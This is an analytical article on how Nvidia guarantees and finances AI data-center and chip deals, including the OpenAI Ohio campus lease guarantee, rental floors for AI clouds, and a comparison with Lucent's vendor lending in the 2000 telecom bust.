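Nishball and colleagues give an example for one of Nvidia's newer chips. In the first year, the AI cloud rents the chip to customers for $6.75 an hour, and Nvidia has guaranteed a minimum of $3.68. The cloud keeps the $3.68 and shares the other $3.07 with Nvidia. If Nvidia's share is 40 percent, Nvidia gets $1.23 and the cloud ends up with $5.52.

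If no customers came, Nvidia would rent the chip at the minimum price. The cloud company's owners would roughly break even or lose a little, but the lenders would still be repaid. Banks therefore base their loans on this case. They want the income at the minimum price to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments, which usually lets the cloud company borrow 70 to 80 percent of the cost.

In the same example, the cloud company earns a yearly return of 25.4 percent with Nvidia's support, compared with 40.7 percent if it could build the same project without it. But without that support, the company would probably not get the loan. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), Kress said of Nvidia's side of the bargain that "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rentals.

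These terms are better for Nvidia than the ones in Ohio. They last about six years instead of 20, and Nvidia shares in the revenue if business is good. If business is bad, it at least gets working computers for its money. In Ohio, it could pay billions of dollars for a building that stays empty, and it would share in any success through its stakes in OpenAI and SB Energy.

Nvidia has signed another $20 billion of data center leases itself and expects to transfer them to other companies. The leases run for about 15 years and start in fiscal 2028 and 2029. If no other company takes them over, Nvidia remains the tenant. About $17 billion of the rent is due in fiscal 2032 or later.

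In October, Parekh cited a count by The Information that Nvidia had more than $170 billion "on the line" for AI clouds. The total consists of the $105 billion for Ohio, the $36 billion of purchase promises, the $20 billion of leases, about $7 billion invested directly in AI clouds and the $3.5 billion of lease guarantees. More than 60 percent of it is therefore for OpenAI's campus, whose landlord, SB Energy, is not an AI cloud.

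Borrowing without such support was becoming more expensive. Parekh reports that yields on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15 percent in October, up from about 10 percent in the middle of the year. A developer borrowing $160 billion for construction at 15 percent would need about $25.6 billion a year in rent over 20 years, compared with roughly $19.5 billion in SB Energy's backlog. It probably could not find lenders for a 20-year term at any interest rate.

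In November, Nvidia described its support to investors more cautiously. Kress said the support would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were in place, and that Nvidia was carefully considering which companies to help. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) applies these conditions to the Ohio guarantee. The conditions may be meant mainly for AI clouds, since the Ohio contract sets its own starting point at the beginning of each lease. Which starting point applies makes little difference to SB Energy's construction lenders.

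### Five hundred billion dollars for chips

The Ohio guarantee does not cover the chips, the most expensive part of the campus. On 10 August, one week before signing the guarantee, Nvidia announced a plan to bring in outside money for chips. It signed memorandums of understanding with six financial firms: Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Nvidia (2026) expects the partnerships to raise more than $500 billion from other investors over time.

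The announcement describes "compute financing platforms" for AI labs, AI clouds and other businesses, but gives few details of how they would work. The most likely model is Anthropic's chip financing, since Apollo and Blackstone arranged that too. Under that model, a financing company would buy Nvidia's chips with investors' money and rent them to a lab, which would pay over the chips' working life instead of upfront. Nvidia would receive payment on delivery.

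The main unanswered question is who would cover the loss if OpenAI stopped paying. Kress said in August that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits" and that Nvidia was not making loans. If she meant that Nvidia would offer no guarantee, OpenAI's lenders would be in a similar position to Anthropic's class B lenders, who charge 8.5 percent and supplied only $4.5 billion. OpenAI is losing far more money than Anthropic, so it might have to pay a higher rate. If Nvidia did cover the shortfall, as Broadcom does, its exposure to OpenAI could grow to several times the $105 billion.

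The amounts would also cover less than they appear to. According to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026), Nvidia was discussing $350 billion of chip financing for Ohio in July. That alone would take up 70 percent of the $500 billion, which six competing firms would have to raise while also serving Nvidia's other customers. Investors who wanted to limit their exposure to OpenAI would be unlikely to agree to such a large share.

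In August, all six partnerships still depended on final agreements, and none of those agreements seems to have been announced by early December. Nvidia's $100 billion investment in OpenAI also began as a preliminary agreement and never happened in that form. The financial firms have more reason to go ahead, because they earn fees and interest on such deals and have already completed one for Anthropic. But OpenAI does not need chips for the Ohio data center until 2028, so there may be no deal for some time.

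### Who would bear the loss

| Project and user | Who builds or owns it | Who borrows | Who pays if the user defaults | Length of the promise | What that company gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio buildings, OpenAI | SB Energy | SB Energy | Nvidia, up to $105 billion for the first nine | 20 years, falling | A site reserved for its chips |
| Google chips, Anthropic | A financing company | The same company | Broadcom, on $30 billion of debt | Unpublished; probably the chips' working life | Chip sales |
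| Five data centers, Anthropic | Small developers | The developers | Google, if Fluidstack fails | 10 to 15 years in the deals with known terms | Chip sales and rights to shares |
| Hyperion, Meta | Blue Owl's funds and Meta | Blue Owl's side of the venture | Meta itself, up to a cap | First 16 years | The right to leave early |
| Abilene, OpenAI | Crusoe; Oracle buys the chips | Crusoe and Oracle | Oracle, with no cap | 15-year lease | Its margin on the cloud contract |
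| AI clouds' chips, many users | The AI clouds | The AI clouds | Nvidia, by renting at a minimum price | About six years | Chip sales and a share of revenue |

In every case except Meta's, lenders rely on a richer company than the one that will use the computers. Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation only a month before its chip financing, and investors still wanted Broadcom to cover most of the debt. They would probably have wanted a similar guarantee for any AI lab, which makes it less likely that SB Energy demanded a guarantor for the Ohio deal because it had seen something alarming in OpenAI's accounts.

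The Ohio guarantee is unusual in combining a single tenant, a single site and a very long term. Nvidia's promise to a typical AI cloud ends within six years of the chips' delivery, but six years into an Ohio lease, much of the guaranteed minimum value would remain. The share would be 70 percent if the value falls in a straight line, or 81 percent if it falls like a loan balance. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four years ago, so nobody can know much about what its business will look like six years into a lease.

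Buildings are better security than chips over such a long period. A data center shell with a working grid connection should still be useful in 2040, while a chip bought in 2028 will be worth very little by then. But a chip is easier to move or rent to someone else.

As in Ohio, none of these arrangements reduces what the company pays for computing once it is running. Meta can pay from the advertising business it had before Hyperion, and Anthropic's losses are small. OpenAI has made the longest commitment of the three and is losing the most money.

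### The telecom boom

Critics of the AI deals often compare them with supplier lending in the telecom industry around 2000. Lucent, which made network equipment, lent new phone and internet companies money to buy its products. By the end of its 2000 fiscal year, it had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, more than a quarter of its annual sales, excluding businesses it didn't keep.

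One of those customers was Winstar, which offered wireless broadband to offices. In 1998, Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's network. Winstar never earned enough to cover its debts, and it filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more money. Many other young carriers failed at about the same time. They had all borrowed expecting internet traffic to grow fast enough to fill their networks, and together they had built far more capacity than customers would pay for.

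Lucent wrote off loans and also lost the sales that those loans had been paying for. The lost sales were much larger than the write-offs. Lucent's revenue from continuing businesses fell from about $29 billion in fiscal 2000 to $21 billion in fiscal 2001 and $12 billion in fiscal 2002.

Relative to sales, Nvidia has promised about as much as Lucent did. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, or $463 billion at a yearly rate. Its $118 billion of guarantees is about 25 percent of that. Adding the July figures for the purchase promises and the leases it hopes to pass on brings the share to about 38 percent.

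Nvidia's customer base is also shifting as Lucent's did. Lucent had long sold to large, established phone companies before it pursued start-ups. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's sales to the biggest cloud companies grew 13 percent from the previous quarter, while sales to everyone else grew 25 percent, according to the venture investor Tunguz (2026). Kress estimates that AI labs alone will account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year.

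Tunguz adds that Nvidia's customers now take about 60 days to pay, up from 45, and attributes the change to easier payment terms. The extra 15 days amount to roughly $16 billion of credit at July's rate of sales, twice the total Lucent had promised. This credit is less worrying, though, because it lasts weeks instead of years. Some customers also pay in advance, and Nvidia received $15.6 billion this way in the first half of its fiscal year.

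The comparison with Lucent fails because Nvidia generates far more cash. Lucent's operations produced little or no cash in the two years before the crash, so it had none to spare when customers defaulted. Nvidia's operations produced $74.4 billion in six months, and it spent $4.4 billion of that on buildings, equipment and similar assets. In the following quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, and it could stop doing so if it had to pay out on guarantees.

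If Nvidia's revenue fell by 57 percent, as Lucent's did, it would drop to just under $200 billion a year. As a rough estimate, Nvidia would still earn about $110 billion before tax at today's profit margins and operating expenses. But it has promised to buy $87 billion of components and manufacturing capacity in fiscal 2028, and with revenue that low, it would need only about $49 billion of them. If it had to pay for the rest anyway, its pre-tax profit would fall to about $73 billion. If instead falling prices cut its gross margin from 75 to 50 percent, its pre-tax profit would be about $62 billion.

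On those figures, Nvidia could pay the whole $105 billion for Ohio in about two years, or somewhat longer after tax, even in a slump as severe as the one that nearly destroyed Lucent. This estimate assumes that its other commitments stay near their present size, which is doubtful if it supports another lab, exercises its option on the second half of the campus or guarantees chip loans. Nvidia also holds more than $90 billion of shares, many of them in AI companies that would lose value in the same slump.

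SB Energy's lenders therefore have much better protection than Winstar's had. OpenAI's position is more like Winstar's own, because it is building ahead of its revenue with a supplier's help and needs demand to grow quickly enough to pay for the new capacity while its competitors add capacity too.

Demand looks stronger now than it did for telecom networks in 2000. Much of the fiber laid during the boom never carried traffic before its owners failed. In 2026, AI clouds have customers who pay in advance for chips not yet installed. Nishball and colleagues report that some clouds ask for the full value of a one-year contract up front. Customers would not agree to that if they could easily find computing power elsewhere. But telecom suppliers also had full order books until shortly before the crash, and some of today's demand comes from labs spending investors' money.

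Asset life matters more for what would happen afterward. Fiber lasts for decades, so the companies that bought the failed carriers' networks cheaply could wait for traffic to catch up. The Ohio buildings would also remain usable if somebody paid to maintain them, but the chips would not stay useful long enough. If demand arrived five years late, a new owner would have to spend tens of billions of dollars on new equipment before the campus could earn anything, and OpenAI's lenders would recover little from the old equipment.
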